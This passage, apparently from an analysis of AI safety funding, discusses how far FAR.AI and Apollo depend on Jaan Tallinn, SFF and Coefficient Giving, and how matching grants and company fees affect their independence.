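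Treating everything Tallinn supports as effective altruism is also questionable. In 2026 SFF recommended that he give $295,000 to the Institute for Family Studies and $250,000 to a project on self-governing jurisdictions, neither of which is a typical EA cause. SFF shares many people and grantees with the movement, but Tallinn has his own interests. If he counts as an independent donor, FAR.AI's early funding was more diverse than it looks, since he provided two-thirds of its published grants through 2023. Its funding would then have become less diverse, because Coefficient Giving has largely replaced him.

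On the available evidence, FAR.AI still depends financially on the network, because it could not replace Coefficient Giving. Apollo has probably moved further away, because it can raise venture capital and sell a product, but it has not disclosed enough about its income to show how far. If fees from AI companies are its main income, Apollo will depend on the companies it is supposed to check instead of on a few donors.

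The large funders also seem to want other donors to join them. On its home page, which Longterm Wiki preserved in March 2026, Coefficient Giving says it "partners with leading donors". If new donors joined, grants would depend less on Moskovitz's fortune, but the same staff would still choose many of the recipients. SFF's matching money, which made up most of its 2025 recommendation for FAR.AI, puts more direct pressure on applicants to find other backers. A matching offer works best for a group that can find a donor outside the network. If FAR.AI can meet the condition with a grant from Coefficient Giving, it could collect the full amount without becoming any more independent.
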